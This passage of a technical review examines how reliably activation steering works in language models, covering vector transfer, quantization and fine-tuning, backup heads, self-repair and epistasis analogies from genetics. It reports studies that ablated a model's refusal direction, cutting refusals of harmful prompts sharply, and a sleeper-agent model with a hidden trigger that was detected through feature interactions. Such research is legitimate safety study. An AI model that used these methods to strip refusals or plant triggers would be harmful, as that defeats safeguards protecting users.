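A vector for a different aspect of reasoning transferred more successfully. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) built a vector for reflection, in which a model pauses to recheck its work or change its approach. They subtracted it to make the reasoning shorter. They built the vector in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and also applied it to Nemotron and DeepScaleR, which have the same architecture and similar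 training data. On 500 math problems, accuracy rose from 60.8% to 78.4% in the source model, from 66.2% to 81.6% in Nemotron and from 72.6% to 81.2% in DeepScaleR. Errors fell by 45%, 46% and 31% respectively.

These models may all be easy to improve in the same way. All three had a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. With a limit of 1,024, the unsteered source model solved only 18.2% of the problems, so it often fails because it runs out of tokens. Almost anything that shortens the reasoning without damaging it should help. Zhuang and colleagues also didn't build vectors in the two recipient models, so their results can't be put on the same scale as those of Sinii and colleagues.

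Vectors can keep working across much longer stretches of training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) took vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo-3-7B and added them to the finished model. Vectors from the first 0.22% of pretraining already had an effect, though later ones generally had a larger one. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, an angle of more than 70 degrees. That is still much closer than chance, since two random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. The results were similar in a second model, Apertus-8B.

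In this test, Moskvoretskii and colleagues kept each vector's direction but scaled its length to a fraction of the typical length of the recipient's activations, because activation length changes a lot during training. A developer who reused the old coefficient without this correction could get a much weaker or stronger effect.

### Mapping a vector into another activation space

Models of different sizes have activation vectors of different lengths, so moving a steering vector between them requires a map. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that a simple one exists when two models share a tokenizer (the rules for splitting text into tokens) and have learned from the same data. For some pair of layers,

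$$h_T(x) \approx A\,h_S(x) + p,$$

where $h_S(x)$ and $h_T(x)$ are the states of the source and target models on the same text $x$, $A$ is a matrix and $p$ a constant vector. Their reasoning is that both models learn the same underlying features, and each squeezes them into its own smaller space. To find $A$ and $p$, they ran both models on about ten million tokens of text, recorded the states at layers of similar relative depth, and minimized the average distance between the two sides of the equation.

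A steering vector is a difference between states, so the constant $p$ should cancel and $v$ should become $Av$. Bello and colleagues add $p$ anyway, which gives every mapped vector the same component, unrelated to the behavior. States have 2,304 coordinates in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B, so vectors mapped by $A$ from the smaller model to the larger one miss more than a third of the larger model's dimensions.

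Even so, a vector from the 2B model reduced the 9B model's refusals of harmful requests about as much as the 9B model's own vector did, in a test with 15 responses at each strength. Bello and colleagues also steered the 9B model on the multiple-choice questions of Tan and colleagues, and the matching answer's leads with mapped vectors were highly correlated with its leads with native vectors. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both sets of leads come from the same model and questions. If the lead before steering were 5 logits on some questions and −5 on others, the correlation would be high even if the mapped vector did nothing. Bello and colleagues mention that Oozeer and others, working at the same time, got mixed or negative results with affine maps, the kind in the equation above.

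A better comparison subtracts the model's unsteered baseline. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. It mapped truthfulness and sentiment vectors from each model to the other two, and chose strengths so that the mapped vector and the target model's own vector changed the target's predictions on neutral text equally. The mapped vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vectors.

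They also moved probes, which detect a concept in the activations without changing anything, and these kept 81% to 91% of their accuracy above chance. A concept may therefore be hard to steer in another model even when a probe moved there can detect it. A mapped vector may work poorly partly because the map is inaccurate, even if the original vector was good. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the texts about the two concepts.

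Choosing the layer is also difficult. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained maps between 42 pairs of models and let each target layer draw on any mixture of source layers. The best maps used a band of neighboring layers, and restricting them to a single layer made the match worse. So a vector built at layer 13 of one model may have no exact counterpart at any one layer of another.

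### After an update

A developer who has tested a steering vector will eventually change the model. One of the mildest changes is quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) built new vectors in compressed copies of four models and compared them with the originals. The cosine similarity was at least 0.989 with 8 bits per weight and 0.945 with 4 bits. They didn't add the old vectors to the compressed models, but *One Vector or Many?* (2026) includes a similar test of steering maps, which can push different states in different directions. In Gemma and Granite models, a map removed 88% to 92% of the toxicity whether it came from the full-precision model or the compressed one.

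Quantization can still invalidate other parts of a test. In Bhandari and Wade's experiments, quantizing Mistral 7B to 4 bits lowered its accuracy on math problems from 54.5% to 36.5%, even without steering. An earlier finding that the steered model was still good at math would no longer hold after quantization, even though the vector didn't cause the drop.

Fine-tuning is riskier. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) wrote steering directly into the weights of five models, removing the direction for refusal or amplifying the one for brevity, and then trained the models on ordinary data. Removing the refusal direction cut the average refusal rate on harmful prompts from 90% to 6%. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, brought it back to 61%, although only about 0.1% of the examples were refusals. Reinforcement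 learning from human feedback, which used different data, left it at 7%. The brevity steering kept an average of 73% of its effect after supervised fine-tuning and all of it after reinforcement learning, but results varied widely between models. After supervised fine-tuning, the brevity effect grew by about a fifth in two models and vanished in another.

The same supervised fine-tuning raised the refusal rate only from 90% to 94% in models without the edit. A developer who checked only the unsteered model would have concluded that the update had little to do with refusal and missed the loss of most of the steering effect.

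This is a harsher test than most steering vectors will face, because the models were trained with the edit in place and could adapt to it, as the cells in the oldest yeast deletion library probably did. A model that gets its vector only after fine-tuning can't adapt this way. Glass and colleagues suspect that adding the old vector again after fine-tuning would not restore the effect, but they didn't try it. They recommend computing a new vector and retesting the behavior after each round of training.

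After 8-bit quantization, a brief check that the old results still hold is probably enough. After fine-tuning, old results predict the direction of the average effect in a closely related model reasonably well, but they predict its size poorly. Training that rewards the opposite behavior can remove most of the effect.

A model update may change a vector's effect on individual questions more than it changes the average effect, but none of these studies counted how many questions changed direction. Suppose a vector pushes the answers to 30% of questions the wrong way before an update and 30% afterwards. If the two groups of questions overlap only by chance, the effect has changed direction on 42% of questions.

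## Backup pathways that offset an intervention

An intervention can also have less effect than expected because other parts of the same system compensate for it. Language model researchers call this compensation "self-repair" when it follows an ablation, and they first described it in detail in GPT-2 small.

### Spare heads in GPT-2

GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behavior to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which work in three main steps:

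1. At the second "John", some heads detect that this name has appeared before, and where.
2. At the end of the sentence, other heads read that information and turn the attention of the next group away from "John".
3. Three heads, the name movers, attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers, the heads that copy "Mary", with averages from sentences about unrelated names. "Mary" lost only 5% of its logit lead over "John", and heads that had contributed little before were now copying the name. Wang and colleagues called the eight most influential of these heads backup name movers. Four of the eight closely resemble name movers even in the intact model. Of the other four, two copy both names equally and two copy the repeated name.

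The name movers matter more than the small effect of this ablation suggests, as their direct effects show. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds directly to a word's logit. Because the residual stream is a sum, one can calculate this by multiplying the head's output by the model's final matrix, keeping the final normalization fixed. If a head adds 0.5 to the right word's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up the other 0.3.

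In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same thing in a 7-billion-parameter model recalling facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. They removed one attention layer at a time. The damage was usually less than the layer's direct effect, even though later layers also lost an input. At middle layers, the rest of the network restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this recovery came from a later attention layer that added more than before. The rest came from feed-forward layers that normally lower the logit of the leading word and now lowered it less.

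This result also ruled out an early explanation from Wang and colleagues, who had suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. The model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout and still compensated.

### Compensation without a backup

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several families of models and measured the effects on ordinary text. On average, the remaining network compensated for part of the lost effect, but the amount varied erratically from token to token. For the same head, it restored almost nothing on some tokens and more than the whole loss on others, where removing the head improved the prediction.

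Normalization produces some of this compensation without any backup component. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream vector shorter. The final normalization divides by that length, so every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the right word has a logit of 15, of which one head contributes 0.5. If removing the head shortens the vector enough to scale up everything else by 2%, the logit becomes 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they call this a rough figure.

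They also found neurons that partly cancel what earlier heads write. If a neuron subtracts 0.7 for every 1 that a head adds, removing the head also ends the subtraction, so the net loss is only 0.3. The neurons responsible vary from prompt to prompt. In one small model, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of the tokens examined.

This cancellation should also work against additions. If the same neuron responds to a steering vector as it does to the head, a vector that directly adds 1 to the logit will raise it by only 0.3 overall. Rushing and Nanda added a head's own output to the residual stream just before that head. Some heads then contributed less than usual, in proportion to the amount added, and others contributed more. The heads that contributed less may respond to a signal that their task is already complete. A steering vector that resembles the finished result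 could therefore reduce the model's own contribution to that result. Rushing and Nanda didn't test steering vectors, so the size of this effect on them is unknown.

### Removing the backups as well

A backup does little until the primary heads are gone, so tests on an intact model can easily miss it. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, published a method in July 2026 that looks for backups directly:

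1. Choose a primary set of heads, such as the three name movers.
2. Remove each other head on its own and measure how much the model's output changes.
3. Remove the primary set, then remove each other head in addition, and measure the further change.
4. Rank the heads by how much larger their effect is without the primary set than with it.

The measure of change gives more weight to words to which the intact model gave a high probability. Step 4 compares a head's effect in two contexts, as the epistasis formula does. The second factor here is the whole primary set.

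In GPT-2 small, the new ranking placed a randomly chosen backup name mover above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best standard method for estimating each head's importance in the intact model reached 67%. Ranking heads by how closely their activity tracked that of the name movers in the intact model reached 93%, but removing the heads it chose matched the effect of removing the known backups less closely. The new ranking's top eight heads included only four of the eight known backups. Gong and colleagues also removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage. The known backups then ranked slightly below average, so they respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

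The table shows how much of the right name's lead, originally 2.57 logits, disappeared when Gong and colleagues removed the heads separately and together.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate losses | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |
| Random set of the same size | – | About the sum of the separate losses |

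Within each group, the effects nearly add up, so an experimenter who tested the name movers only with one another would have found no interaction. The interaction is between the groups, and it nearly doubles the damage. Even then, the right name keeps about half of its lead, so the model must have other ways to identify it.

The name movers directly contributed 2.52 to the lead before they were removed. Afterward, the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to 0.39. The known backups therefore account for only about half of the compensation. Some of the rest probably comes from heads that normally suppress the copied name and now have less to suppress. Wang and colleagues had found two such heads.

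To check that the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backups at their original outputs. The lead fell by a further 0.57. They also weakened the name movers by varying amounts. The backups' output grew by about 4% when the name movers lost a quarter of their strength, 8% when they lost half and 15% when they lost all of it. A partial intervention, which is what most steering is, can therefore trigger compensation too.

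The evidence from other models is less direct, because nobody has labeled their backups. Gong and colleagues removed four induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, from each of eight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They then removed ten more heads chosen by their method, and the total damage was 1.9 to 22 times as large as when the ten were chosen at random. But an older method based on gradients did about as well on average, and in three of the models, removing the next-strongest induction heads did more damage. These tests show that other heads share the work in larger models, but they don't show that those heads were inactive before the first four were removed.

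### Models that restart in the middle of an answer

Spare heads and normalization act while the model computes a single token, but compensation can also happen over the course of an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (February 2026) described steered models that went off topic, generated text pointing this out, and returned to the question while the vector was still active. They call this endogenous steering resistance (ESR).

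In one experiment, five models answered 38 requests for explanations while each answer was steered toward an unrelated feature. The features came from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while being steered toward a feature for human body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation of probability, with a stray reference to optics.

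McKenzie and colleagues tuned the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100 for relevance. A judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each answer into attempts wherever the model explicitly started over, and scored each attempt. Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 answers, and its last attempt was better than its first in about half of these, giving an ESR rate of 3.8%. The rate was below 1% in Llama 3.1 8B and in the 2B, 9B and 27B Gemma 2 models.

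Only the 70-billion-parameter model, of the five tested, showed much ESR. It differed from the others in more than size, so the results don't establish that larger models resist steering more. McKenzie and colleagues say that they can't separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training. They also steered the 70-billion-parameter model earlier, 41% of the way through its layers compared with 48% to 62% for the others, which left it a greater share of its layers in which to recover. They chose the earlier layer partly because ESR was easier to interpret there.

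Several further tests narrow down the cause.

| Change to the experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| No steering | No restarts in 7,892 answers |
| Vectors made from Wikipedia articles | ESR rate of 3.6% |
| 26 features linked to staying on or going off topic set to zero | ESR rate of 2.8% |
| 26 random features with similar activity set to zero | ESR rate of 4.2% |
| 20 new questions on other subjects | ESR rate of 5.0%, and 30–45% lower with the 26 features set to zero |
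| Instruction to stop and get back on track when off topic | ESR rate of 14.8% |

The first two rows show that steering causes the restarts whether or not an autoencoder is used. The tests with features set to zero show that some internal features contribute, but they don't establish that the model has an off-topic detector, because about half of the 26 features were more active in on-topic text, and removing either half reduced ESR.

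A further control suggests that the model mostly reacts to its own text. McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and had the same model continue them without steering. The model started over in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. In comparable answers with the vector still active, it started over in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. The off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, and the steering vector makes restarts less likely and less successful.

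It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic afterward. The recent text is now relevant, which should help because a model tends to continue on the same topic. To measure how much it helps, McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of steered continuation for 447 cases of ESR. Continuations with no earlier text scored 8.7 for relevance, those that followed a relevant passage of matching length scored 30.4, and those that followed the model's own correction scored 54.5. Relevant text explains about half of the improvement.

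The other half may not need a special mechanism, because the words of the correction may be a stronger cue than an ordinary relevant passage. Selection may also contribute. ESR by definition includes only answers that improved, so if the 447 cases met that definition, their corrections were already known to have worked, while the matched passages were not selected for success.

The 3.8% rate doesn't count models that drift back to the question without saying so. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge to detect these silent recoveries, but it gave high scores to many answers in which a human saw little improvement, so they didn't use its figures.

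### Duplicate genes

In genetics, the closest counterpart to the name movers and their backups is a pair of duplicate genes. A copying error can duplicate a gene. If both copies still make similar proteins, deleting either one may do little harm, but deleting both is very harmful. The histone genes *H3f3a* and *H3f3b* may compensate for each other's loss in this way in mice. *Role of duplicate genes in genetic robustness against null mutations* (Gu, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2003) estimates that duplicates compensate for at least a quarter of the yeast gene deletions that have no visible effect.

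Natural selection is unlikely to preserve a gene that is useful only when another fails, and training is similarly unlikely to produce a head that works only after an ablation. Backup genes and heads therefore probably have other functions. Rushing and Nanda report that, on more general text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names in the intact model too. Wang and colleagues likewise thought training was unlikely to produce exact duplicates. They suggested that heads with different roles across all text could look redundant on one narrow task. If so, a backup may take over on the test prompts but not on other text.

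### Knockouts that are milder than knockdowns

A cell can also respond to a mutation by making more of a related protein. In *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015) compared a knockout of *egfl7*, a gene active in zebrafish blood vessels, with a knockdown, which interferes with a gene's RNA but leaves its DNA unchanged. The knockdown caused severe vessel defects, but fish with the knockout had no obvious ones.

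Toxicity from the knockdown chemical couldn't be the whole explanation, because the knockout fish were less affected than normal fish when Rossi and colleagues gave it to both. Unlike the knockdown fish, the knockout fish also had higher activity in a group of related genes.

*Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation* (El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues, 2019) traced this response to the breakdown of faulty RNA. Many knockout mutations leave the gene producing RNA with an early stop signal. The cell destroys this RNA, which somehow increases the activity of genes with a similar sequence, a process called transcriptional adaptation. When a mutation prevented the gene from producing any RNA, the related genes didn't become more active, and the defects could be more severe.

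The result of an ablation depends partly on the method used, just as the result of disabling *H3f3b* depends partly on how the experimenter disables the gene. Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens on which one head had its largest direct effects. Setting the head's output to zero caused normalization to scale up the other contributions on all of these tokens, while replacing it with the head's output from another text did so on 91%.

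In zebrafish, a complete loss of a gene's function can do less harm than a partial loss, but no experiment on neural networks seems to have found the same effect. In GPT-2, the damage grew steadily as Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers.

### Hsp90 and hidden variation

Hsp90 is a chaperone, a protein that helps many other proteins fold, so it acts as a general buffer rather than a backup for one gene. In *Hsp90 as a capacitor for morphological evolution*, Rutherford and Lindquist (1998) studied fruit flies with reduced Hsp90 activity. Some of the flies had deformed eyes, wings or legs, and the kind of deformity depended on the strain. The strains already carried the genetic variants involved, but these had little visible effect when Hsp90 activity was normal.

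Goldstein and Ehrenreich note that the effects of disturbing Hsp90 also depend on the strain in yeast and in the plant thale cress. They say the Hsp90 studies are arguably the first evidence that a single background effect can involve many locations in the genome.

*Selection Transforms the Landscape of Genetic Variation Interacting with Hsp90* (Geiler-Samerotte, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) found that in yeast, Hsp90 tends to reduce the effects of variants from natural populations but increase those of new mutations. Selection has probably removed many of the variants whose harmful effects Hsp90 would increase, and left those whose effects Hsp90 hides.

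Normalization is perhaps the closest thing a transformer has to a general buffer, since it softens the loss of almost any component that agrees with the rest of the residual stream. The comparison with Hsp90 suggests testing whether several models that behave alike begin to differ when normalization is disturbed in the same way in each, which nobody seems to have done.

### How quickly each system can respond

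| Response | What changes | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Backup heads, cancellation, normalization | Activations | One token |
| Restart in mid-answer | The text that the model reads | Part of an answer |
| Compensation through fine-tuning | Weights | A training run |
| Transcriptional adaptation | Gene activity | Hours to days |
| Compensating mutations | The genome of a population | Many generations |

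A cell can compensate for an intervention by changing how active its genes are, and a population can do so by acquiring new mutations. A language model's weights stay fixed while it runs, so it can compensate only through paths created during training or by responding to text it has already written.

A fixed model therefore can't build up a tolerance to a steering vector, as a body can to a drug. Given the same text, its internal response to the vector is the same the thousandth time as the first. Lasting adaptation requires training. For example, Glass and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to restore most of the refusals that their edit had removed.

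### Which kinds of steering are at risk

Backup heads mainly undermine interventions that remove something. A developer who ablates the heads behind an unwanted behavior may find that others take over. Worse, the backups may stay inactive on the test prompts and become active on different ones. Removing a direction at every layer is safer than removing a few heads because it also blocks any backup that writes in that direction, though not backups that write in other directions. Backup heads can also mislead a developer who uses ablation to choose what to steer, since the most important heads may appear to do almost nothing when their backups compensate for the ablation.

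Cancellation and normalization are a bigger concern for added vectors. When a developer measures a vector's effect on the model's answers, the result already includes any compensation, so it needs no further correction. But the amount of compensation varies from token to token. This could explain part of the variation that Tan and colleagues found between questions, though nobody has measured how much.

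ESR matters for long answers, and a multiple-choice test scored only on the answer letter can't detect it. It probably interferes more with vectors that make the text obviously wrong than with those that change its tone or honesty, because a slightly more flattering answer is still on topic and gives the model little to correct. McKenzie and colleagues deliberately left out most abstract features because models have trouble detecting their influence as abnormal, and they didn't test steering for honesty or refusal.

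The instruction about getting back on track nearly quadrupled the ESR rate, so a system prompt that tells a model to check its work might unintentionally weaken a steering vector's effect. Training could do the same. When McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction, it started over more often under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. Models trained to reason at length already correct themselves mid-answer without steering, but none of the study's five models had been trained that way.

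## Combined interventions and interactions between features

In GPT-2 small, removing the name movers and their backups together did nearly twice as much damage as expected from removing each group separately. This result covers one combination in one model, whereas yeast geneticists have tested millions of combinations of mutations, enough to estimate how often two or three mutations interact and in which direction.

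### Double knockouts in yeast

A robot crosses a yeast strain that has a mutation in one gene with an array of other strains, each with a mutation in a different gene, and selects the offspring that inherit both. Yeast can't live without its essential genes, so for those the strains carry versions that fail only at higher temperatures. Colony size serves as the measure of fitness, with normal yeast at 1. If $f_i$ and $f_j$ are the fitnesses of the two single mutants and $f_{ij}$ is that of the double mutant, the interaction is

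$$\varepsilon_{ij} = f_{ij} - f_i f_j .$$

If one mutation cuts fitness to 0.9 and another cuts it to 0.8, the double mutant should have a fitness of 0.72. If its fitness is only 0.50, the interaction score is −0.22. A negative score means the combination is worse than expected, and a positive score means it is better.

The most extreme negative interaction is synthetic lethality, in which yeast survive either mutation alone but die with both. This can happen when two genes provide alternative ways of doing something the cell needs. Positive interactions often occur when two proteins are parts of one molecular machine, because losing the first stops the machine and losing the second makes no further difference. When each deletion alone gives a fitness of 0.5 and both together also give 0.5, the score is +0.25, even though the second deletion didn't help the cell. *Mapping DNA damage‐dependent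 genetic interactions in yeast* notes that the sign of an interaction is therefore a clue to whether two genes act in parallel or in series.

Costanzo, Wallace and colleagues (2010) examined 5.4 million gene pairs, covering about 75% of yeast genes. The follow-up, *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* (2016), covered more than 23 million double mutants. Yeast has only about 18 million possible gene pairs, so some must have been tested more than once. The study found about 550,000 negative interactions and 350,000 positive ones, or 2.4% and 1.5% of the double mutants.

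Even so, single deletions miss most of the ways to kill a yeast cell. About 1,000 of its 6,000 genes are essential on their own. Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues (2018) put the number of synthetic lethal pairs among the nonessential genes at about 10,000 in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Genetic Interactions*. Genes in the same pathway or protein complex tend to have the same interaction partners, so a geneticist who knows what a gene does can often guess where to look for its interactions.

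### Triple knockouts and larger combinations

Six thousand genes make about 36 billion triples, 2,000 times the number of pairs. Kuzmin and colleagues sampled them by crossing 182 double mutants with an array of 1,182 single mutants. They scored each triple by

$$\tau_{ijk} = f_{ijk} - f_i f_j f_k - \varepsilon_{ij} f_k - \varepsilon_{ik} f_j - \varepsilon_{jk} f_i ,$$

which subtracts whatever the pairs already explain. Suppose the single mutants have fitnesses of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and only the first two interact, with a score of −0.10. Their double mutant then has a fitness of 0.62, and the triple mutant should have 0.62 × 0.5 = 0.31. If its fitness is 0.11 instead, $\tau$ is −0.20.

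Of the 195,666 triples tested, 3,196 (1.6%) had a negative interaction. Kuzmin and colleagues didn't count positive ones, which are harder to measure accurately. They estimated from one well-studied pair that the screen missed about 40% of real interactions and that about 20% of its reported interactions were false. Correcting for both would raise the share to roughly 2.2%. A second screen by the same group, whose data Chitra and colleagues reanalyzed, found 2,466 negative interactions in 256,861 triples, or 1.0%.

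About two-thirds of the three-gene interactions in the first screen strengthened an interaction that pairs of the genes had already shown. The other third appeared where tests of pairs had found no interaction. For example, the genes *MDY2* and *MTC1* each interact mainly with genes for cell polarity and for the early steps of protein transport. Yeast lacking both genes were also sensitive to losing genes for DNA repair and for modifying transfer RNA, which have no obvious connection with protein transport.

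If 1.6% of all 36 billion triples interacted, there would be about a thousand times as many negative interactions among triples as among pairs. Kuzmin and colleagues estimate about 100 times as many, or some 55 million, which is about one triple in 650. Their figure is lower, presumably because about half of the double mutants in their main set had at least a weak negative interaction between the two genes, which is true of few pairs in general.

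Interactions can also involve more than three genes. Taylor and Ehrenreich (2014), in *Genetic Interactions Involving Five or More Genes Contribute to a Complex Trait*, traced an unusual colony shape in yeast to variants at five places in the genome. At each place they identified one gene whose deletion made the trait disappear. When a trait needs all five variants, adding four or fewer to a strain that has none will have no effect on the trait. *Highly Combinatorial Genetic Interaction Analysis Reveals a Multi-Drug Transporter Influence Network* cites other combinations of four, five, seven and more than twenty genes.

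Interactions can also change with the strain. Chari and Dworkin's flies already had a wing mutation, so the 74% of effective segments that acted differently in the two strains are candidates for interactions that depend on the strain. Even if imperfect detection inflates that figure, it is risky to apply a map of interactions from one strain to another. *Mapping DNA damage‐dependent genetic interactions in yeast* reports that geneticists have done the vast majority of this mapping under a single standard growing condition.

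### Interactions measured inside networks

Nobody seems to have run a comparable screen inside a neural network. The existing measurements each cover a few components and use different outcomes, so their effect sizes can't be compared directly.

The closest counterpart to synthetic lethality is a pair of rows in DNABERT-2 that Tzanakakis and colleagues reported in September 2026. Each row writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. They measured the model's loss on hidden stretches of human DNA. Higher loss is worse, so a positive interaction here corresponds to a negative one in yeast. Removing both rows cut the typical probability of the right token by a factor of nearly eight, and almost all of the increase in loss came from the interaction between the rows (epistasis of +2.01).

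When Tzanakakis and colleagues halved both rows instead of removing them, the epistasis was +0.05. In the Taylor expansion, the interaction between two shifts is proportional to the product of their strengths, so halving both should divide it by four and leave about 0.50, ten times the measured value. An interaction can therefore be almost undetectable at half strength and still be severe at full strength.

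The same study tested whether this pair was the only exception among ten prominent rows. It fitted an additive model, with a separate effect for each row, and a pairwise model, which added a term for each of the 45 pairs, then tested both on new combinations. The additive model explained 52% of the variance at half strength and 58% with full removal, while the pairwise model explained 89% and 79%. The original pair had the largest of the 45 terms in both cases. Interactions between pairs clearly matter in this set of rows, and the 21% of variance left unexplained with full removal could include interactions among three or more rows.

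Interactions can also differ in sign within a single layer. In SmolLM2-1.7B, Tzanakakis and colleagues removed three rows in pairs and measured the percentage increase in loss on ordinary text:

| Rows removed | Sum of separate increases | Increase when removed together | Interaction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 and 161 | 986% | 867% | −120 |
| 227 and 749 | 701% | 773% | +72 |
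| 161 and 749 | 289% | 2% | −287 |

The last pair is the case of suppression described earlier, but losing the same row 749 made the loss of row 227 somewhat worse.

Results are more uniform in Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of single cells. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) set sparse-autoencoder features to zero and measured the change in features at a later layer. The interaction measure is the combined effect divided by the sum of the separate effects, so 1 means that the effects add up. An earlier study of 20 feature pairs found a median of 0.74. In this paper, the ratio for eight triples was about 0.59, and only 7 of 5,000 measured effects were larger than the sum of the separate effects.

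Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy deepens as more features are removed, but overlap between pairs is enough to predict that. If three features each have an effect of 1, removing two together has 0.74 times their summed effect, or 1.48, which is an interaction of −0.52. Three such interactions would reduce the triple's effect from 3 to 1.44. The observed ratio for triples implies 1.77, so the third-order term is positive, about +0.33. Most of the features also came from the same biological pathway, where overlap is expected, so a random sample might give quite different results.

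A third kind of measurement estimates interactions without removing anything. It uses a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of many layers at once from one set of features. For each neuron in a feed-forward layer, *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) finds the feature that contributes most to the neuron's input. Every other active feature then counts as interacting with that one, in proportion to its own contribution and to the strength of the neuron's output. The result is an upper limit on the error from ignoring all but the main feature. It has no sign, and it doesn't measure epistasis, because two features can score high even where the neuron responds linearly and their effects simply add up.

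The study applied this measure to a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories and to a "sleeper agent" version, trained to repeat a hostile sentence after a trigger word. In the sleeper version, the trigger and part of the hostile sentence had much higher interaction scores than typical tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data did not include the trigger. This is an early result from one very small model, but it suggests that a planted behavior may be detectable from how features combine.

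The amount of interaction also depends on how researchers choose the features. In the same network, keeping only the main feature at each neuron preserved 10% of what the full set of features could reproduce when the features came from an ordinary crosscoder, and 63% when they came from a crosscoder trained to keep interactions low. Geneticists have less freedom to choose their units, because genes are physical and researchers can't redraw them to make the interactions disappear.

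### Adding several steering vectors

A developer may want a model to be concise, cautious and honest at once. The obvious approach is to add one vector for each:

$$h' = h + \alpha_1 v_1 + \alpha_2 v_2 + \dots$$

In 2024, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots found that combining steering vectors was largely unsuccessful. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) reviews that result alongside several partial successes. In one, Stolfo and colleagues combined two simple instructions, such as limits on format, by adding the vector for each at a different layer. None of the earlier studies established why some combinations work and others don't.

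Part of the answer is geometry. If $\theta$ is the angle between two vectors, their sum moves the state along the first one by

$$\alpha_1 \lVert v_1\rVert + \alpha_2 \lVert v_2\rVert \cos\theta .$$

Adding a second steering vector doesn't change the push along the first vector's direction if the two are perpendicular. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) measured cosines between steering vectors in the middle of Llama-3.2-3B. The cosine was −0.45 between the vectors for a concise and an expert tone, and +0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic tone. If the vectors have equal lengths and coefficients, adding both vectors in a pair, rather than just one, reduces the push along each vector's direction by 45% for the first pair and increases it by 46% for the second.

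The vectors' lengths also matter. For another set of traits, Ghasemi and colleagues found that the longest vector was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at an early layer and 1.4 times as long at a middle one. If two vectors had a cosine of −0.45 and one was 2.8 times as long as the other, adding both would move the state away from the shorter vector's trait, since 1 − 2.8 × 0.45 = −0.26. Scaling all vectors to the same length prevents this reversal but doesn't change the angles between them.

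Adding more traits can also weaken each one, even if none opposes another. Suppose the text stays readable only if the total shift has a length of at most 1. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length can then be at most about 0.71 long each, and three can be at most about 0.58.

ORBIT is designed to avoid these problems. It finds the small set of dimensions that the chosen traits occupy, checks at each token which traits the current state opposes, and rotates only the part of the state within those dimensions toward the missing traits. It can also add a push. The table shows how much the targeted traits' scores rose compared with unsteered text, on a scale of 0 to 10, averaged over three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

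| Traits steered at once | Tones, summed CAA vectors | Tones, ORBIT | Personality traits, summed CAA vectors | Personality traits, ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

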